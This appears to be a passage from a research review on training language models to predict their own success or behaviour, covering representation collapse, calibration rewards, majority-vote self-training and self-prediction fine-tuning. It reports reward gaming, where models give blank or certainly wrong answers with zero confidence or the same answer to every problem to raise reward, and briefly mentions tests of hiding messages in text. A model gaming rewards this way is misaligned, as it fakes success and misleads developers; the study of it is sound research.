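½ E‖W_p W x₁ − sg(W x₂)‖²,

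where sg is the stop-gradient. They proved that without it, W decays to zero if the pressure on it stays above some positive level.

With a single unit, their equations reduce to a small extension of the last example. The two versions of the image share a signal with variance 1, and each has its own random part with variance v. Again s is the scale of the representation and w is the predictor's weight. Without the stop-gradient, s changes at the rate

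−[(1 − w)² + v(1 + w²)] s.

The first term in the brackets disappears once the predictor reaches w = 1, but the second always remains, because nothing in one random crop can predict the random part of the other. So if v is above zero, s decays to zero from any starting point.

With the stop-gradient, training can change s only through the forecast, and the rate becomes

w[1 − (1 + v)w] s.

This is positive as long as w is below its best value, 1/(1 + v), so the representation grows while the predictor is learning. The table gives the final scale when w starts at 0 and both weights have the same learning rate.

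| Random part of each version | Training | Final scale from a start of 0.5 | Final scale from a start of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (v = 0) | Full gradient | 0 | 1.73 |
| None (v = 0) | Stop-gradient | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| v = 0.25 | Full gradient | 0 | 0 |
| v = 0.25 | Stop-gradient | 0.94 | 2.15 |

The first row is the same calculation as for the self-predicting unit. It suggests that repeating Premakumar and colleagues' experiment with a stop-gradient on a would be informative. If the networks still became simpler, the explanation could not be that the loss directly shrinks the target activations.

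Stop-gradients don't prevent collapse unless there is also a separate predictor. Without one, w is fixed at 1, so the growth rate is −vs and the representation again decays to zero. Tian and colleagues found that even a separate predictor can fail. They trained SimSiam with a linear predictor on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and it reached 68.1% accuracy. Forcing the predictor's matrix to be symmetric reduced this to 0.1%, no better than guessing. In their theory, giving the predictor a higher learning rate can avoid this failure.

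*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2023) studies networks that predict their own representation of an environment's next state, and contrasts this with learning to predict rewards, where the environment supplies part of the target. The paper proves that if the predictor is always at its best fit and the target has a stop-gradient, training rotates the representation's components together without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so components that start out different can't become the same. Similarly, in the single-unit case, s stops changing when w is at its best value.

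Tang and colleagues then tested representations with two components on 100 random environments. The components started at right angles and stayed nearly perpendicular when both safeguards were in place. They became more alike when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. The theorem assumes that training is continuous and that the predictor is refitted at every moment, but real training takes finite steps and the predictor lags behind.

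### Slow collapse and misleading losses

Collapse can begin long after training seems to have succeeded. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained networks to match each image's representation to its label's, with both representations learned during training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept falling. The label representations were moving closer together, which made them easier to match but harder to tell apart.

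In their mathematical model, the cause is a small share r of images that fit no single label. An image that could be a 4 or a 9 pulls the representations of both labels towards itself. If v_i is the representation of label i and v̄ is the average over all labels, training can come to rest only where

v_i = (1 − r)v_i + r v̄.

This requires every label to have the same representation unless r is zero, in which case their representations stay distinct. The collapse takes about 1/r times as long as the initial learning, or roughly 20 times as long with 5% ambiguous images (r = 0.05), so a short training run would show only the improvement before the collapse.

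Ambiguous images, like the sampled acts in the worked example and the random crops in Tian and colleagues' model, leave an error that no forecast can remove. Training reduces this error by changing the thing being forecast. A network that predicts its own activations from those same activations has an error only while its predictor is still learning. Training can shrink activations during that period, and the single-unit case shows that some may never recover.

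Yao and colleagues also showed that a stop-gradient, combined with a shared layer that transforms the representations before matching, can keep the labels apart. On MNIST, this kept accuracy high, and the loss no longer fell to the very low values it had reached during collapse. They tested this in one run of 200 passes through the data and warn that collapse may still occur occasionally, particularly in longer runs.

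A stop-gradient changes the path of training but not which networks have the lowest loss. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant representation still minimises a common self-predictive loss with a stop-gradient. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a representation is good, and the same applies to self-prediction loss as evidence of self-knowledge.

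Next-token training gives language models some protection against collapse, because a model that gave every text the same internal state could not predict the next token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added self-prediction to this training. A small extra network had to predict the model's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. Using a stop-gradient on the target still improved performance in their tests. The models formed more compact internal states and did better on tests of reasoning and planning than models trained only to predict tokens.

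Shrinking targets are an unlikely explanation for that result, since the stop-gradient removes the direct pressure on them. The training also requires more than copying the present state, because the model has to predict the next state from the current one and a single token. To do this, it has to summarize the earlier text in its current state, which encourages compactness for a useful reason. But a compact state may also have lost information, and the self-prediction error alone would not reveal this. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model's internal states collapse, this error vanishes while its token predictions fall back to overall word frequencies. The paper recommends reporting the error in predicted states, the token loss, and the number of independent directions that the states occupy.

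## Rewarding a model for forecasting its own success or agreeing with itself

A language model that answers questions can also state how likely each answer is to be right. Developers can train this forecast of the model's own success by reinforcement learning, using a reference answer to check whether each response was right. The reward depends on both the forecast and the answer, so training can increase the reward by changing either.

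### When a wrong answer scores best

Let q be the chance that an answer is right and p the confidence that the model states. The outcome y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is −(p − y)², its expected value is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), so a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. On a hard question, the easiest way to get this score is to give a blank answer with a stated confidence of 0.

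Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a point for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

y − (p − y)²,

which has the expected value

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)².

For any answer, the honest forecast p = q gives the highest average score, which is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, and a blank scores 0.

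The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it doesn't have this property. With an honest forecast, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected reward is zero when p, the chance that the answer is right, is 0. It falls to −0.31 at about p = 0.27 and returns to zero at about p = 0.65. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model therefore gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

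| Chance of being right, honestly stated | Correct minus squared error | Correct minus twice the squared error | Correct plus logarithmic score | Squared error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

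Damani and colleagues' theorem gives the general condition. Let S(p, y) be the penalty on the forecast and λ the bonus for a correct answer. For a proper score, the expected reward of an honest forecast changes with p at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The bracket is the extra penalty for turning out right instead of wrong after stating a confidence of p. When p is low, a correct answer is a surprise, and the bonus for it has to outweigh this extra penalty. With squared error the bracket is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. With the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. A larger bonus therefore narrows the range of p over which the expected reward falls, but can't eliminate it. Even with a bonus of 5, the expected reward falls as p rises from 0 to 0.7%. For any bounded proper score, a large enough bonus does eliminate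 this range.

Too much weight on the squared error has the same effect as the logarithmic score. If the weight is k and an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward with an honest forecast is (1 − k)p + kp². *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this reward is safe at every confidence level only if k is at most 1. If k is greater than 1, the expected reward falls as p rises from 0 to (k − 1)/(2k), and stays below zero until p reaches (k − 1)/k. With k = 2, an answer that is certain to be wrong therefore has a higher expected reward than one with a smaller than even chance of being right.

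Suppose a user accepts the model's answer only when its stated confidence is at least t. The user then gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that the RLCR reward (k = 1) is exactly twice the user's average score over all thresholds t from 0 to 1.

The reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer, p, from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a reward for correctness alone, but only 0.0075 to p². A correct answer with a stated confidence of 0 also earns the same as a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) attributes unstable training to such overlap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, and proposes a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

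### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives results on new questions with both paragraphs present. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

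| Reward | Accuracy | Squared error of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, with a second model trained to give the confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
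| Squared error only, applied just to the confidence and the analysis before it | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The model trained only on correctness claimed near-certainty almost every time, which at 63% accuracy gives a squared error of 0.37. RLCR reduced this to 0.21 with almost the same accuracy, so the improvement came from the forecasts and not from a more predictable rate of success. The improvement is less dramatic than it looks from the calibration error, because a model that stated 62% for every question would have a calibration error of zero and a squared error of 0.24. RLCR's forecasts did vary between questions, but they separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence 69% of the time.

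The second model did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and better on mathematics problems, where its squared error was 0.15 and RLCR's was 0.17. These results give little reason to think that the RLCR model used knowledge of itself that an outside observer lacked. RLCR had a clearer advantage on six other sets of questions, with a squared error of 0.21 against at least 0.27 for the second model.

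The model trained on squared error alone had no reward for answering correctly. It started from the version with 63% accuracy and ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, forecasts that were perfect because the answers were all wrong. Applying the reward only to the text after the answer prevented this, much as a stop-gradient would, although training could still have changed the answers through the shared weights. The resulting forecasts were hardly better than always forecasting 62%.

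The logarithmic score didn't cause collapse on HotpotQA, but it did in a small test task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to guess the next one. Its chance of success was usually well below 65%. With the logarithmic score, it nearly always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% with squared error. Damani and colleagues think the data and the size of the model determine whether collapse occurs. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told the model it could give the invalid answer. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, this kind of training uses only confidence values that the model already samples, so a response that would earn more reward has no effect until the model happens to try it.

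Researchers disagree about whether a single reward should train both abilities. Damani and colleagues suggest that the goals may reinforce each other. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that their gradients conflict and trains them separately, using the share of correct answers among several attempts as the target for confidence. This target is less noisy than a single outcome. Using it is also closer to scoring the forecast against the success rate itself, which removed the incentive to behave predictably in the last section's worked example.

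### Rewarding agreement

All these rewards need a reference answer. When there is none, a developer can sample several answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues call this self-rewarded training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). The majority answer works as an unstated forecast of the model's behaviour, and the model earns a reward for each answer that matches it.

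If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability q, two independent samples agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

Rewarding agreement rewards a reduction in q(1 − q), the unpredictability term of the squared loss. The reward does not depend on the other term, the inaccuracy of the forecast, or on whether the answer is correct. The same holds for a majority vote among three samples. For that case, Ding (2026) calculates in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that the average update moves the log-odds of the answer in proportion to q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is the downhill slope of q(1 − q) with respect to the log-odds.

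For a single question, such training makes the model more certain of whatever it already tends to say. Answers with a probability above one half become more common, and those below it rarer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 if it stays the majority and each update raises its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and notes that the answer may be wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

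### Early gains

Despite this, training on agreement often improves accuracy at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. Its accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level. For two of the training sets, training on agreement worked about as well as training with the true answers.

Part of the explanation is that a majority answer is right more often than a single one, so a model that gives its majority answer every time becomes more accurate without learning anything new. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports this pattern after 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training on true answers. But the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points,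 compared with 9.9 for training on true answers.

Sharpening each answer separately would not change the majority, so it does not explain those 2.6 points. Wilson and colleagues point out that a training step adds up the gradients from many questions, and that a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong majority answer therefore does little damage if errors on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions. In five models, the average update from majority answers pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within measurement error.

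To test this explanation, they corrupted the true labels. Flipping 20% of them at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Flipping a similar share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the corrupted and true updates to 0.29, and flipping about 30% by this rule made the update point slightly away from the true one. The errors in the self-assigned labels were initially harmless and unrelated, but over nine training steps they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

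### The same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues' third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on the test problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The self-assigned reward jumped at the same time, as the model began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. On an easier set, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

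Other experiments found similar results with different models and rewards. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same problems with five rewards, one for agreement and four for the model's confidence in its own text. Performance rose and then fell in nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions under majority voting but collapsed after 500 steps. Of the models tested in that paper, only a model with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting gains from voting. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

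The form of collapse depends on which behaviour raises the reward most easily. He et al. found that rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), responses under several confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. With a reward for correct code, they were still about 5,300 tokens long.

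Sharpening each question separately should leave a model with many different answers, some of them wrong. It doesn't explain why the model gives the same answer to all of them. Ding attributes this to the weights that questions share. In Ding's model, the log-odds of the answer to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ affects only that question, v affects all N questions, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. For example, v could be a general preference for a particular number. If half the questions favour each answer, their effects on v cancel out, but random sampling soon upsets the balance slightly. While questions are still undecided, a small shift in v makes more of them push the same way, so the shift grows. With three samples per question, this happens as long as the probabilities are between about 21% and 79%. Once the model is more certain than that, the shift shrinks.

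The outcome is a race. Each question gets only 1/N of the training, so with more questions it takes longer for the model to make up its mind about each one. The shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so a larger training set gives it more time. Collapse occurs above a critical number of questions,

N ≈ ln(1/δ)/(λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In one set of simulations, where the model began with a 62% preference on each question, the threshold was about 536 questions. Models that started outside the undecided range never collapsed.

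This agrees with an otherwise puzzling result from He and colleagues. They trained every run for 600 steps and varied only the number of problems. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently failed with 512 or more.

Ding also tested the explanation on a small Transformer that had to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. In one version, the network processed the input in both orders and subtracted the results, so that any shift common to all inputs cancelled out. This version never collapsed. Adding a shared shift back made it collapse, and stronger shifts made it collapse more often. The theory predicted individual results less well. In 71% of cases, measurements of the network before training correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, and real networks collapsed more often than predicted.

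### Delaying collapse

Several methods delay or prevent the fall in accuracy, but most leave the incentive in place. Shafayat and colleagues found that labelling 1% of the problems was enough to tell when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse through three passes over the data. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), accuracy fell sharply on three models trained with plain majority voting, but stayed stable with a method that also compared answers across rephrased questions. A model that gave the same answer to every question would still get full marks under this method, since rephrasing a question would not change its answer.

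Small training sets work for a different reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 test problems, it soon reached the same answer on each attempt at almost any given problem. The reward could then rise no further, so training stopped changing the model before it learned to give one answer to all the problems, and its accuracy stayed high.

Ding tried to prevent collapse directly, with a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across questions. This worked in the simplified model. The Transformer also stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were confident and balanced between the two options, but had nothing to do with the sums. Checking only for variety across questions would have missed the problem.

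Fixed labels do remove the incentive. Shafayat and colleagues recorded the original model's majority answers before training and rewarded agreement with those. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, even though some labels were wrong, because the model could no longer change the labels by changing its behaviour. But fixed labels may be less useful. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but produced updates that contained much less of the improvement gained by training on true answers.

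### Why an outside check matters

Suppose a model answers 7 to every problem. Its answers always agree, so a reward for agreement is at its maximum of 1. If the model is instead rewarded for matching the true answers, its average reward is the share of problems whose answer is 7, which may be 1% or less, even though its answers are just as predictable. Combining correctness with a confidence score would not help if "correct" only meant "matches the majority". In the RLCR formula, p² would then be the squared chance that the model agrees with itself, and answering 7 every time with 100% confidence would get the full reward.

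The check can work without a known answer. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof. He and colleagues argue that such checks stay reliable as the model changes. Their experiment used a weaker version, in which the model checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, where finding a sum that reaches a target number is hard but checking it is easy. The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, as training began to exploit their mistakes, and then recovered. Its accuracy on the puzzles kept rising and ended well above that of a model rewarded for confidence. The checker shared its weights with the solver, so this is weaker evidence than a test with a separate program would be.

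Most self-predictions are about behaviour that has no right answer, such as whether the model's next number is even. The closest substitute for a right answer is a record of how the model behaved before training.

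## Fine-tuning language models on records of their own answers

Binder and colleagues trained each model on records of its own answers, which they collected by running the model on the bare prompts at temperature 0. Training made a single pass over about 30,000 examples per model, and they did not update the records along the way.

The training prompts came from six datasets. In some, the model had to finish a sentence from Wikipedia or name the next country or colour in a list. In others, it answered science questions or chose between two business decisions, one of which brought more wealth or power. Binder and colleagues kept another six datasets for testing, including lists of animals, sentences from stories, and choices between short-term and long-term gains. The models had to forecast the same properties in both sets. For example, a model learned to forecast the second character of its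 Wikipedia completions, and then had to forecast the second character of an animal's name. Success on the test therefore shows that the skill carries over to new prompts, but doesn't show whether it carries over to new properties.

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the test datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. After training, GPT-4o beat that baseline on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its answer. Part of the rise may come from learning to answer instead of refusing. Untrained models refused about half of the questions about their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong forecast.

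### Comparison with a second model

A model might learn to forecast itself from patterns in its records, just as an outsider could. To test this, Binder and colleagues used cross-prediction, in which a second model trains on the same number and mix of records about the first. If the records were all that mattered, the second model should predict the first as accurately as the first predicts itself.

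| Model being forecast | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model forecast itself better than the other could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A lack of training data doesn't explain it either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy in forecasting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage in forecasting itself was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested.

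The second model may have been at a disadvantage because its training questions still asked what "you" would answer, although the correct reply described another model. Binder and colleagues doubt that this mattered after tens of thousands of examples, and their early experiments support this view.

Self-prediction training had slightly changed the first model's behaviour, so the researchers trained the second model on fresh records of the changed behaviour and scored both models' predictions against it. The first model had learned from records made before the change, so outdated information can't explain why the second model predicted less accurately. The gap of 13 to 17 points is also unlikely to have arisen because the first model's behaviour became more regular, since that would have helped the second model too.

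However, like accuracy alone, the comparison doesn't show whether the forecasts changed to match the behaviour or the behaviour changed to match the forecasts. Suppose a model answers "cat" but forecasts that its second letter will be "e", and training happens to change its answer to "bear". The forecast is now right. A second model that never saw this prompt has no information about the change, so the first model gains an advantage without having learned anything about its original behaviour.

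### Probabilities and changed behaviour

Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models could forecast probabilities. For each of 1,000 new prompts, they sampled 20 answers and 20 forecasts at temperature 1. They grouped outcomes by actual frequency and compared each group's frequency with its average forecast. When Llama forecast the second letter of its animal names, the mean gap was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after. Cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3.

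This is surprising because records made at temperature 0 contain only the model's most likely answer. A record of "cat" looks the same whether its probability was 60% or 99%, so the trained model must have got that information from somewhere else. Llama's forecasts were clearly better calibrated than a second model's for the first word and the second character, but not for ethical choices or multiple-choice answers. A small average gap can also result from errors that cancel out.

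In another test, the researchers took a version of GPT-4o already trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This new training data included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its forecasts partly kept up, matching the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. At least 43% matched neither. Fine-tuning on more of Claude's answers destroyed the model's ability to predict itself, though early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help to preserve it.

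Mode collapse, in which a model starts giving the same answer to many prompts, could have inflated the match between the forecasts and the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues therefore discarded some test cases with common answers, so that the answers had the same entropy before and after the change. Suppose that a model answers 50 of 100 prompts with an even number before fine-tuning and 80 afterwards, which lowers the entropy of its answers from 1 bit to 0.72. Discarding 60 of the 80 even cases leaves 20 of each kind and brings the entropy back to 1 bit. A model that always forecasts "even" then scores 50% instead of 80%. After this adjustment, GPT-4o's forecasts still fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

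The adjustment rules out the simplest form of mode collapse, in which a model gives the same answer across prompts. But behaviour can become easier to predict without any fall in this entropy. If a model learned to match the parity of the last number in every list, half of its answers might still be even, but anyone who knew the rule could predict whether each one would be even or odd. Cross-prediction would reveal such a rule if the second model learned it. The adjusted results that Binder and colleagues report are also for the fine-tuning on Claude's answers, so they don't show how much of the original rise from 32.6% to 49.4% came from more regular behaviour.

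### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own behaviour by self-simulation. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", its early layers might compute "Fuji", as they would if given the prompt alone, and later layers might then extract the "u". Both steps would happen before the model produces any text.

Self-simulation would explain why a second model predicts the first model less accurately, since its own layers might produce a different answer. It would also explain how forecasts can follow a change in behaviour without new training, because the weights that produce the new answer also help produce the forecast. And if the early layers represent several possible answers with their probabilities, the forecast could reflect those probabilities even though the records don't contain them.

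If models forecast themselves this way, training on records made at temperature 0 could make their behaviour more regular. The model in the earlier example answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. At temperature 0 it answers "cat", so the second letter in its record is "a". A model that simulates itself forecasts "a" with a probability of 70%, which gives a logarithmic loss of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Training can lower this loss by making the forecast more confident than the simulation, or by making "cat" and "bat" more likely. Records sampled at temperature 1 would remove this incentive, because 70% of them would have "a" as the second letter and the average loss would be lowest at a forecast of 70%. This follows from the theory, but Binder and colleagues did not test it.

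In early experiments, most models did no better than the baseline at predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would name a story's main character, or how long their answer would be. These failures are partly what we would expect if models forecast their behaviour by simulating it, because a network can't compose a whole review before producing its first word. Binder and colleagues left these properties out of their main evaluation, so the average accuracies cover only properties that models had some chance of predicting.

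In the sycophancy test, Llama learned to forecast whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", with an accuracy of 74.5% against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same records, reached 76.5%, so Llama could have made its forecasts without any special access to itself, perhaps from visible clues such as the difficulty of the question.

Self-prediction training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after self-prediction training and 0.49 after training on similar tasks that did not require self-prediction. The only clear gain was on a subtask in which the model predicted its own tokens, where its score rose from 0.26 to 0.41. Binder and colleagues saw no clear improvement in models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves or to hide messages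 in text.

### Does a good forecast require introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that self-simulation falls short of introspection in the strong sense. The simulated answer gives a model information that an outsider lacks, but the model only computes an answer in the usual way and extracts a property from it, which doesn't require representing its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view, attributing models' greater skill at modelling themselves than others to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. This objection matters little to anyone who only wants accurate forecasts, since a simulated answer is as useful for that as an introspective one.

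*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard. As Singh and colleagues summarize it, a self-report must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The forecasts in Binder and colleagues' experiment can't meet that standard, because anyone can run the bare prompt with about as much computation as asking for a forecast takes.

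Singh and colleagues regard a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between items such as flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The researchers randomly set how much weight each person gave to each of five attributes. The training data contained the choices but not these weights. When asked how much weight they gave each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their actual choices. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess these weights.

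The team then fine-tuned the models on examples of accurate reports, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people not covered by those examples. Reports about preferences the models had before any fine-tuning also improved, from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70. But the models may have stored facts about their preferences during fine-tuning and then recalled them, rather than simulating their own behaviour. A self-prediction based on a stored fact can go out of date when behaviour changes, whereas a simulation would change along with it.

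### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Testing whether a model gives way to a user means comparing its answers to two prompts, one with the user's opinion and one without. *Would this change your answer?* turned such comparisons into a general training task. The researchers ran models on real user conversations and had another AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompt to find the cause. They then measured how often the behaviour occurred with each edit. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the output of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30.

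Each training example showed a model its own earlier response, described an edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was yes if the rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had moved by at most 15. The "no" cases were hard because the investigating model had selected those edits as promising. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was trained on about 37,000 examples, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Qwen3.5-397B also served as its own investigating model, so its gains could not have come from a stronger model's findings.

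The researchers then tested both models on hints, which they had not targeted in training. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement. In the other, exam questions came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their response. The approximate accuracies below are calculated from the reported rates of correct and incorrect "yes" answers, with equal numbers of cases where removing the hint did and did not change the response.

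| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" almost every time, and Qwen3.5-397B never did for users' opinions. After training, the larger model ranked the cases better but still said "yes" too rarely, which kept its accuracy low. Both models also improved on new edits to ordinary conversations, including some from a different source, and came close to Opus 4.8.

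Training the models to explain their behaviour freely worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped outside models predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did. That study covered decisions about tables of data, where the causes may be easier to describe than those of odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

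The gains from training on edits did not depend on a model having special access to itself. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on about 24,000 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on as many about the other model. Neither forecast itself better than the other model did. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when they put a model's behavioural record in its prompt. Another model given the same record forecast the first model's behaviour better than the first model did. However, Li and colleagues had earlier found that the same pair of models did have an advantage in predicting themselves when the task involved hints. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that this advantage may be fragile, or that a broader task needs more data before it appears.

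All the correct answers in their training and tests describe the original models, so the accuracies measure how well a trained model forecasts its earlier self. To test whether changes in behaviour during training were making the forecasts less accurate, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty on changes to its ordinary behaviour. The remaining change, measured by KL divergence (which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical), was 0.03, about as much as a model changes when its weights are stored less precisely to save memory. The old answers therefore still described this version well, but its forecasts were no more accurate. A model that simulated itself should have forecast better, so this result fits the lack of a self-prediction advantage.

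### When forecasts follow the behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, did run the trained models again. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if a hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. The correct replies came from the original model. The loss had two parts:

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(P₀ ‖ P)].

The first part rewards the model for giving the recorded reply e to the question q. The second penalizes any difference between the present model's answers, P, and the original model's answers, P₀, to ordinary prompts, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

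The model's behaviour drifted even with the penalty. On exam questions with hints, its forecasts matched its original behaviour 78.5% of the time and its present behaviour about 88% of the time. Where the two behaviours differed, the forecast usually matched the present one, although the model had never trained on records of it. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern for moral judgements and for refusals of user requests. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted much further, and the forecasts matched the original behaviour better than the present one.

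The researchers also checked whether the drifted behaviour was simply easier to forecast. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on records of the tuned model's answers. Its forecasts of the tuned model were 78.5% accurate, the same as the tuned model's forecasts of the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. This check is more direct than matching entropy because it would also detect whether the tuned model had adopted a simple rule that left the mix of answers unchanged.

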